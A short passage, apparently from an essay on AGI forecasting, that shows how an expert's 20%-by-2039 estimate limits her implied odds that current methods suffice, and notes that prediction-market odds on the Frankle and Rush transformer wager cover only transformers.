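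Forecasters' dates can sometimes be used to work out their unstated views on whether current methods are enough to produce AGI. The FRI's experts gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, counting every method. Suppose an expert who agrees also thinks that current methods, if they are enough, have a 60% chance of producing AGI by then. She can give them at most a one-in-three chance of being enough, because 0.6 × 0.33 is about 20%. If she thinks they are more likely than that to be enough, she must expect them to take longer. Only a follow-up question would show which she believes.

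The most explicit forecasts about a paradigm are the odds that Manifold and Metaculus give on the question behind the Frankle and Rush wager. Those odds cover only the transformer, and the outcome won't show whether the leading model is close to AGI.
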